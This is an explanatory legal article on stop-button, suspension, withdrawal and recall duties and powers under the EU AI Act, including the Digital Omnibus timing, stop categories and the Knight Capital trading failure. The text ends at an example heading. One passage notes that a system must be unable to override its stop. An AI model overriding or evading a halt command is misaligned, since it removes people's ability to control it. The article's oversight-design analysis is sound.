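# Stop-button and withdrawal powers under the EU AI Act

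## What stopping, withdrawing and recalling mean in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It works mostly as product-safety law. A company must make a risky AI system safe before selling it, as makers of lifts and toys must do with their products, and public authorities can take the system off the market if it turns out to be dangerous.

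Under the Act, stopping an unsafe system can mean halting it where it is being used, or ordering its maker to stop selling it and to disable the copies already in use. Suppose a recruiter notices that a CV-sorting program is rejecting every applicant over fifty, and presses a stop button. This halts the program only in that office, and its maker can go on selling it. An order from an authority to the maker takes longer to arrive, but it also covers offices where nobody noticed the problem, and it works even if the program has no stop button.

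Different articles govern the button and the order, they bind different people, and since July 2026 they also start to apply on different dates.

### Systems, models and who answers for them

Which power is available depends on a few definitions, nearly all in Article 3 of the Act (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page gives them as amended). An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can integrate into many different applications. A chatbot, for example, is a system that runs on a trained network, which is the model. The same model may also be used in a tutoring app and a law firm's search tool, so halting the tutoring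 app does not affect the chatbot.

A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to strict requirements because of its use (listed in Annex III) or because it is part of a regulated product (covered by the laws listed in Annex I). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of risky uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product. A system's capability does not affect its classification, so even a crude CV-sorter is high-risk, and a very capable chatbot is high-risk only if it meets one of these two conditions.

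Machinery, where emergency stops are most familiar, is now largely outside these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of Annex I for which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Article 14, which contains the stop-button provision, is not one of them. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

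A general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk, and is subject to the extra duties of Article 55, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or the Commission has designated it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities at least equal to those recorded in the leading general-purpose models. Taken literally, this threshold rises with every new frontier model.

The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The deployer is any organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The software company that made the CV-sorting program is its provider, and the employer is a deployer. A student who asks a chatbot for recipes is neither. A company that builds a system and runs it in its own offices is both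 a provider and a deployer.

The Act also covers providers outside the Union if they sell into it. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 2(8) unamended.

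### Withdrawal and recall

Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For example, a reseller might remove an exam-scoring program from its catalogue so that no more schools can buy it. This doesn't stop schools that already bought the program from using it.

Recall, defined in Article 3(16), applies to systems that deployers already have. It means any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The provider of the exam-scoring program could recall it by blocking every school's account. Including disabling makes the definition workable for software, which can't be physically returned.

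Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, not its success, so a recall that reaches half the schools is still legally a recall. A recall concerns a system "made available to deployers". A private user at home is not a deployer, so an app that only consumers use seems to fall outside the literal wording. More importantly, both definitions are about AI systems. Article 93 lets the Commission request the withdrawal or recall of a *model*, but Article 3 doesn't define either term for models.

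The Act also uses a milder word, "restrict", again without defining it. A restriction limits how, where or to whom a provider may make a system or model available, without withdrawing it entirely. For example, the provider might be allowed to supply it only to vetted customers, or everywhere except in one country.

### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can stop | How | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
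| Person overseeing the system | One running high-risk AI system | Interrupts it with the stop function | 14(4)(e) |
| Deployer | Its own use of a high-risk AI system | Suspends use on having reason to consider that the system presents a risk | 26(5) |
| Provider | Its high-risk AI system, wherever it has gone | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaches the Act | 20(1) |
| National market surveillance authority | AI systems on its national market | Requires correction, withdrawal or recall; can restrict or prohibit the system if the company does too little | 79 |
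| AI Office, for systems | Same-provider systems, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines | Uses the powers of a market surveillance authority | 75 and 75a |
| AI Office, for models | General-purpose models | Requests that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |

A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks AI systems on its market and can order corrective action. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models and on some systems. It has no separate legal personality in the Act, where every reference to it means the Commission (Article 3(47)). A same-provider system, such as a developer's own chatbot, is an AI system that the maker of a general-purpose model, or another company in its group, has built on that model.

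The entries for the overseer, the deployer and the provider rest on duties. Anyone may switch off their own software without a law's permission. The Act adds that the provider must make a halt possible, and that deployers and providers must act when they have reason to think something is wrong. The authorities' entries rest on powers over other people's products. The legislators postponed the duties but not the powers, so only the powers apply today.

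### What applies in December 2026

An EU law often enters into force long before its provisions apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provision is "applicable" when a regulator can enforce it. Article 113 of the Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and lists exceptions, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote.

The Omnibus began as part of a package on digital rules that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislators split it off and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the high-risk requirements did. They signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move. The recitals attribute the change to delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the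 technical standards meant to show providers how to comply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including most transparency rules, the powers of national authorities, and the Commission's powers over systems and models |
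| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements, Article 14 among them, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for Annex I systems |
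| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Final deadline for components of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X |

The Omnibus delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III together. Section 2 contains the requirements for high-risk systems and Section 3 the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the chapter list on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A provider's duty to withdraw a faulty high-risk system under Article 20 and a deployer's duty to suspend its use under Article 26 will therefore apply from the same dates as the stop-button requirement in Article 14.

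For a year, general-purpose models were subject to duties that the Commission could not fully enforce. The duties are in Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The power to request a recall is in Chapter IX, as the chapter list on the European Commission's *Article 93* page shows, and only that chapter's confidentiality article applied early. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argued that the investigatory powers should not apply in full from August 2025, although this had been "widely reported". Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the Commission put the start of penalties at 2 August 2026.

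The Omnibus rewrote Article 75 and inserted Articles 75a to 75d, which set out the AI Office's powers over AI systems, without saying when these articles apply. It gives specific dates for other provisions, such as 27 July 2026 for Articles 102 to 110 and 2 December 2026 for the new prohibitions. Articles 75 to 75d have no such exception, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. Someone could perhaps argue for 27 July, the day the amendment entered into force, but the six-day difference no longer matters.

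In December 2026 the Commission can already request the recall of a model, but the Article 14 duty to build a stop function does not bind any provider before 2 December 2027.

Where national authorities exist, they have had their powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their designation under August 2025, but in July 2026 Data Protection Report found most member states still behind and expected designations to drag on for "months and years". The authorities also have few rules to enforce. A recital of the Act in the Springlex copy applies the risk procedure of Article 79 to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules. Because the high-risk requirements are on hold, a CV-sorting program that lacks a stop function does not breach them, and an authority cannot have it withdrawn on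 that ground. Until December 2027, authorities will mostly have the prohibitions and the transparency rules to enforce.

### Systems and models already on the market

For many systems the stop-button duty will arrive later than 2027, or never. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation makes clear that this protects a type and model of system, and not just the individual copies already sold. What counts is the date of the first unit. A company that lawfully sells its first CV-sorting program on 1 December 2027 may go on selling identical copies for years without a stop function, while a rival that starts a day later must build one. (Systems intended for public authorities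 have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

It is hard to say how often software will keep its exemption, since most software changes constantly. Article 3 does not define the Act's phrase "significant changes" in design, and a provider who wants to keep the exemption has a reason to call every update minor.

Article 111(2) exempts operators of older systems from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III, until the systems are significantly changed, although the prohibited practices remain banned. Read literally, this would put an unchanged older system beyond a recall under Article 79, however dangerous it proved. The recital suggests a narrower exemption, because it allows further units to be sold without additional obligations, requirements or certification. That seems to lift the high-risk requirements but leave the authorities' powers in place. The narrower reading fits the Act's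 purpose better, but the article does not settle the question. Other product-safety law remains available under either reading, because Article 2(9) leaves it untouched.

The rules for general-purpose models are simpler. Article 111(3), in the consolidated text on EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not the model changes. Models that reached the market after 2 August 2025 had no transition period. However, the Commission promised a year's grace on enforcement, which ended on 2 August 2026, to signatories of the Code of Practice. Model providers can use this voluntary code, dated July 2025, to show that they meet their duties.

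## Building the stop function that Article 14 requires

Article 14, "Human oversight", lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The first four are to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too readily, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The fifth, in Article 14(4)(e), is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

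The Act sets no response time, layout or test for this function. The provider has to derive them from a few general phrases, and the assessor has to judge the result against the same phrases. Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems do this assessment themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and regulated products.

The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14; the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no passage of it as amended. But the Omnibus made it less certain how fully the article applies to some regulated products. A new Article 2(13), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where the product laws in Section A of Annex I already give equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, so a company that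 builds AI into lifts may not know before then whether it must meet Article 14 in full.

### The clauses one by one

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The word "effectively" means the design must work in practice, so a halt command that the overseer can't find, or that takes effect after the damage, does not meet the requirement. The clause doesn't require constant monitoring, and whether people press the button in time also depends on the deployer.

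Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider of a CV-sorting program should therefore expect some employer to use it to choose whom to dismiss, and should check that the stop function works in that use too.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the CV-sorter, a halt control on the recruiter's screen would be a built-in measure. An instruction for the employer's IT department to cut the program's access to the applicant database would be a deployer's measure.

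Read literally, Article 14 lets a provider leave stopping the system entirely to the deployer. But the provider must identify a stopping measure before selling the system, and the measure must be one the deployer can realistically carry out. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet can close its account but can't reach the server the system runs on. A provider of a hosted system will therefore find it hard to justify having no built-in stop.

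The opening words of Article 14(4) require the provider to enable people to exercise all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This lets a provider scale the stop function to the risk, and it probably lets some providers omit it. For example, a stop function would be no use in a program that marks a batch of exams in two seconds and then ends by itself, though the overseer still needs to be able to reverse the marks. There is much less justification for omitting it from a system that runs all day and acts without human approval. An assessor should expect a provider who omits the stop function to explain in writing which other measure deals with the same risk.

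The Act says that an overseer must be able to "intervene" in a system's operation or "interrupt" it. Intervening means changing what the system does while it runs, for instance by lowering the amount of power that a grid controller may shift. Interrupting means halting it. Because of the "or", a provider could argue that a system complies if its overseer can adjust it but not halt it. The sentence can also be read more strictly, with the stop procedure as the means of doing either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a paper on compliance testing, takes a looser view and presents the stop button as one example of how an overseer might intervene or interrupt. No court has settled the point. Building both functions is the cautious course, since adjusting a system is of little use once nobody understands what it is doing.

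A "similar procedure" could be a typed command, a physical switch or a short checklist. The overseer must be able to carry it out directly, because Article 14(4) is about what the people assigned to oversight can do. A telephone number for asking the provider's staff to consider halting the system therefore seems insufficient.

### Where the safe state came from

Point (e) ends by requiring a procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked this clause and ended at "similar procedure". EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of legal texts, shows how several phrases changed by printing the proposal beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

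| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function | Button or similar procedure | Adds a halt in a safe state, with an exception | Keeps the safe state, drops the exception |
| Qualifier on all five abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| How well overseers must understand the system | "fully" | "sufficiently" | "properly" |
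| Risks to the environment | Not included | Included | Not included |
| Investigation after an incident | Not mentioned in Article 14 | Oversight must allow it | Not mentioned in Article 14 |

Parliament's exception would have applied where human interference "increases the risks" or would harm the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The first half was arguably redundant, because a system that becomes more dangerous when stopped has not come to a halt in a safe state, and the provider must find a better way to stop it. The second half would have mattered more, because almost any halt harms performance. Without the exception, a provider can't simply plead that a stop would make the system work less well, though some will no doubt try to make that argument under "appropriate and proportionate".

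The Act doesn't define a safe state. The sensible meaning is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. A provider therefore has to know what depends on the system as well as what the system does.

### Immediate cut or controlled stop

Machine builders have worked on stop functions for much longer than software developers, and their standards define three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, summarises them in its guide to the emergency-stop standard EN/ISO 13850. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately, and its movement ends in an uncontrolled way. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the drive keeps its power throughout, as Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* page explains.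 The machine's risk assessment determines which it needs.

These categories carry over well to software, though they do not bind AI providers under Article 14, least of all for machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the article's direct reach. A category 0 stop would kill the process and revoke its passwords immediately. A category 1 stop would let the system finish or undo its current task, pass its work to something else and then shut down. A category 2 stop would pause the program but leave it loaded and connected. wenglor's *Stop Category* page reserves category 2 for changing operating modes, not for stopping in the event of danger. By the same logic, a pause that leaves an AI agent with its network connections and passwords should not count as its emergency stop.

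The right choice depends on what happens after the system stops. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* page lists both recruitment and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III, and Article 14's stop requirement has to work for both. If a recruiter stops a CV-sorter, the applications wait in a folder until someone reads them. Stopping it is harmless as long as the employer's software doesn't reject unread applications when the deadline passes.

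A system that balances an electricity grid is another matter. (Annex III covers only safety components of the electricity supply, so assume that this system is one.) Supply and demand have to match from second to second. If the controller suddenly goes silent, the grid's frequency can drift until protective equipment disconnects power stations or whole districts, and the stop button will have caused the blackout. A provider might reasonably design the two functions like this:

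| Design choice | CV-sorting program | Grid-balancing system |
|---|---|---|
| Type of stop | Immediate cut | Controlled stop, with an immediate cut in reserve |
| Extent | The whole program | One region or function first, then the whole system |
| What takes over | Recruiters reading by hand | A simpler automatic controller, then control-room staff |
| Who can trigger it | Any recruiter using it | Trained operators on shift |
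| Safe state | No application rejected because nobody read it | Supply and demand still in balance without the AI system |
| Test | Press it on a working day | Rehearse in a simulator, then in a planned live handover |

The fallback is the expensive part of the grid system's stop function, because it has to be ready before the AI system is disengaged. That means maintaining a second controller and having staff practise regularly. Article 15, on robustness, lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to handle faults, so the provider may be able to use the same fallback for both articles.

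Stopping a single function is often safer than stopping everything, but the provider must have separated the functions in advance. If one process both forecasts demand and sends commands to power stations, the operators can't stop the commands without losing the forecasts.

### The kill functionality of algorithmic traders

For software, the closest precedent in EU law is a rule for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Trading algorithms are not on the Annex III list, so the rule is only an analogy, but it is far more specific than Article 14. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, which makes a partial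 stop possible.

Cancelling orders is the trading equivalent of an immediate cut. The regulation covers the controlled stop separately, in its article on business continuity. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", have other arrangements for managing any remaining orders and positions, and test all this every year. The AI Act addresses the controlled stop with the words "halt in a safe state".

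A firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, whether it needed to connect all its systems so that one button could cancel everything. ESMA answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it did not. A combination of "procedures and switches" suited to the firm's systems is enough, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. This answer doesn't interpret the AI Act, but it is a sensible way to read "similar procedure" in Article 14.

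Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had nothing of the kind in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. In late July a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders activated old, defective code on the eighth. The old code no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

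The stop came late for several reasons. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run the old code as well.

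Knight's staff looked for the cause while the losses grew, because nobody had decided beforehand who should disconnect the router or when. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that disconnecting it was technically difficult. Knight needed to shut down the router because its orders were turning into trades so quickly that a power to cancel unexecuted orders would probably not have been enough by itself. Even after a shutdown, it would still have held the positions from trades already made, which by the end came to about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in short sales. A safe state for a trading system therefore has to include a plan for the remaining positions.

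### Who can trigger it, how to test it and what to record

An emergency stop on a machine responds to one person's manual action, as Kollmorgen notes, and Article 14 allows the same for an AI system. Its only two-person rule, in paragraph 5, requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, and doesn't apply to stopping. A provider who adds a second approval to the stop function should have a good reason, such as a grid on which a mistaken halt could be dangerous. The machine standard described on iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* page requires designers to guard against inadvertent activation, and a software designer can instead do this with a cover or a confirmation step that takes a second.

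The trading rules assign responsibility more precisely than the AI Act. Firms must know who has critical access to their systems. Under the regulation's chapter *General organisational requirements*, compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach, at all times, someone who does.

After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must automatically disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. Real-time alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event. An AI provider can build in similar automatic stops, and should do so for a fast system. These can't replace the function in Article 14(4)(e), which requires that a person be able to halt the system. The AI Act has no rule on who may restart a system after a halt, so the provider should decide this in the design.

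The system must also be unable to override the stop. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German technology association, advises that providers must build in constraints of this kind. The requirement comes from recital 73 of the Act, which helps to interpret Article 14 but creates no duty of its own. It is still good engineering, because a malfunctioning system may fail to carry out a halt command that it has to process like any other message. A safer design puts the control outside the system, for example in the layer that grants it computing power and network access.

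A test should cover more than whether the button responds. In its press release on the Knight case, the SEC (2013) criticised the firm for reviews that mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, instead of considering how the router might malfunction. For an AI system, an assessor could measure the time from the command to the system's last action, and check which tasks were left half done and whether the fallback took over. The assessor should repeat the test under heavy load and when the system is already misbehaving. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures they have defined in advance, so the provider needs to choose an acceptable stopping time before running the test.

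The final Article 14 omits Parliament's reference to investigation after an incident. But Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help to identify risks, and a halt is clearly one of these. A useful entry would show who triggered the halt and when, what the system was doing, its last action and who restarted it. The log should be stored where a halt can't erase it.

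### From the risk assessment to the instructions

A provider cannot make these choices from Article 14 alone. VDE treats human oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within the risk management system of Article 9. In practice the provider begins with risk management, identifying what could go wrong, how quickly the harm would grow and how a halt would affect people who rely on the system. The provider needs an automatic trip as well as a button if harm grows within seconds, and a controlled stop and a fallback if a halt endangers people.

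The provider then records the results in two documents. The technical documentation, which authorities and outside assessors can examine, must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The instructions for use under Article 13 must describe those measures to the deployer. For the grid system, the instructions would need to explain which stop to use in which situation, how long the handover takes, what the operators must do meanwhile and how to check the system before restarting it. Knight's staff lacked this kind of guidance. According to VDE, deployers have a duty to follow these instructions when operating the system.

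### The draft European standard

Official sources have so far given providers little further detail. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but they do not cover how to meet the requirements, as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft makes clear that human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a provider can't avoid Article 14 by putting a person in charge of the final decision.

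A harmonised standard is meant to supply the detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write one on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers can comply in another way, but they then have to prove compliance themselves.

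The drafters originally planned a single standard, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. The drafters have since split the material. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page shows that part 1 now covers only logging and went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Human oversight has moved to part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published this draft on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

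The table of contents that DIN has published lists "safe state transition" as the last of four intervention functions, after disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Its clause takes up roughly a page. An earlier part of the draft, on risk, has headings for the "reaction timeframe" and for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently accept that some systems will act faster than anyone can stop them. They also divide oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, which fits the view that Article 14 doesn't require constant watching. Separate clauses limit how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures and specify what the instructions for use must contain.

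Two related drafts are also in progress. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 and will matter for the choice between types of stop. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists ISO/IEC DIS 42105, draft guidance on human oversight that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. As international guidance, it would not give providers the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

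Even a detailed standard may leave authorities disagreeing about what is good enough. Algorithmic traders have had far more precise rules for years, yet national supervisors still diverged in their practices on matters including testing and governance, so ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for them in February.

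## Using the stop function, and the duties that follow

Article 14 requires the provider to build a stop function, but the person who has to use it usually works for the deployer. Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do before and after the stop function is needed. The provider must repair or withdraw a faulty system under Article 20 and report serious harm to the authorities under Article 73.

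### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(2), a deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the full text, which the Digital Omnibus did not change. Authority matters most for stopping a system. A recruiter who has to phone a manager before halting the CV-sorting program lacks it, even if well trained. The Act doesn't define "support", but a sensible reading includes enough time to do the job and a technician to call.

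Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise human oversight. A small firm can give the whole task to one employee, but if the system also runs at night or while that employee is on holiday, the firm needs a second person authorised to stop it.

The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so what the overseer looks for depends heavily on what the provider wrote. If the provider of a CV-sorter doesn't include comparing rejection rates between age groups in the instructions, an employer could follow them and still miss that the program is rejecting everyone over fifty.

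Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in the sense of Article 79(1). This threshold is low, since the deployer doesn't need proof or even a known cause. The article has no exception for systems that are hard to do without. A grid operator that suspends its balancing system has to run on the fallback controller in the meantime.

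A deployer suspends a system when it decides not to use it while the risk remains. It must then inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, "without undue delay". Pressing the stop button only halts the system, perhaps for two minutes before a restart, and Article 26 doesn't require a report of every halt. Article 26 also doesn't specify when use may resume after a suspension, but a careful deployer would wait until it knows the cause and has tested the repair.

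Read literally, the duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. It does not cover an employer that uses the CV-sorter to choose whom to dismiss, against the instructions. But that employer must stop anyway, because it is already breaching Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the instructions.

The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law. The exemption refers only to monitoring, so a bank that has reason to suspect a risk must apparently still suspend the system and make the required notifications, as other deployers must.

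Two further duties help when something goes wrong. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. And under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, this assessment must describe the oversight measures and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. It is a natural place to write down who may halt the system and what happens to its work afterwards. (Operators of critical infrastructure systems don't have to make this assessment.)

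### What the provider must do

Article 20(1) covers the copies that other customers are still running. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, importers and its authorised representative, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page.

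The choice depends on how quickly the provider can repair the fault and how much harm the system could do meanwhile. If a wrong setting makes the CV-sorter reject older applicants, and the provider can fix it on its own servers within the hour, that correction may be enough. If the repair will take six weeks, leaving the program running probably would not count as acting immediately, so the provider should disable it and stop selling it until the repair is ready.

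If a provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk, Article 20(2) also requires it to investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer who reported the risk. The provider must inform the market surveillance authorities and any outside body that certified the system. Neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 2 fits a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, because the duty to correct or recall in paragraph 1 depends on a breach of the Act, and paragraph 2 requires the provider to report "the nature of the non-compliance". In practice, a serious danger will usually point to some breach, such as a poor risk assessment under Article 9, but a provider confident in its paperwork could argue that there was none.

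A deployer can become the provider without intending to. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or who substantially modifies one. An employer whose technicians retrain the CV-sorter to fix a fault may have substantially modified it. If so, the employer would be responsible for correcting and recalling its version. Stopping the system and waiting for the provider to fix it avoids this risk.

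### Importers and distributors

Under the Act, an importer is a company in the Union that places on the market a system bearing a non-EU company's name. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available, such as a reseller. Both must hold back a high-risk system when they have reason to think it doesn't conform to the Act. For an importer, that reason must be "sufficient", and an importer must also hold back systems with falsified documents.

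A distributor that has already supplied a non-conforming system must correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that the provider, importer or another responsible company does. A reseller of CV-sorting software usually can't change the code, so it will have to press the provider to act and, in the meantime, stop selling the software. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must immediately inform the authorities and either the provider or the importer.

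Article 23 does not similarly require importers to recall what they have already sold. If an importer learns of a risk before the sale, it must warn the provider, the authorised representative and the authorities, and it must cooperate in any later action the authorities take. This gap is strange because the importer may be the only company in the chain that an EU authority can easily reach. Non-EU providers must appoint an authorised representative, which partly fills the gap.

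### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 the provider must report it to the authority of the member state where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines:

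| Incident | Latest time for the report, from awareness |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disrupted seriously and irreversibly | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The periods in the table are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

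Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft for comment on 26 September 2025. The draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, which is how it interprets "immediately" in Article 26. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's reporting duties.

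The draft would also narrow the reporting duty for fundamental rights to infringements that interfere significantly with Charter rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that need no action. That concern is fair, but Article 3(49) contains no scale requirement, and a warning would be most useful at the first few wrongful rejections.

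Operators of electricity grids must already report disruptions under other EU laws. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Article 73(9) therefore limits AI Act reports to fundamental-rights infringements where an equivalent duty exists. The draft applies this to Annex III systems in critical infrastructure generally, so the two-day deadline for infrastructure would rarely apply. But Article 73(9) exempts *providers* who are subject to an equivalent duty. A software company that supplies a grid operator may have no such duty, and the article's wording would then still require it to report a blackout that its system caused.

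After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. A provider under pressure to release a fix should therefore halt the system, copy the logs and the faulty version, and inform the authorities before installing it.

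Stopping the system in time may mean there is no serious incident to report, but the deployer must still notify the provider and the authority of the risk under Article 26(5).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, while the site's pages for Articles 20 and 26 give the later dates of the high-risk requirements. Formally, the incident-reporting duty already applies. But the Omnibus also postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until Article 6 applies. That argument looks strong, though nothing in Article 73 confirms it.

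### An illustrative example: 3,700 credit decisions

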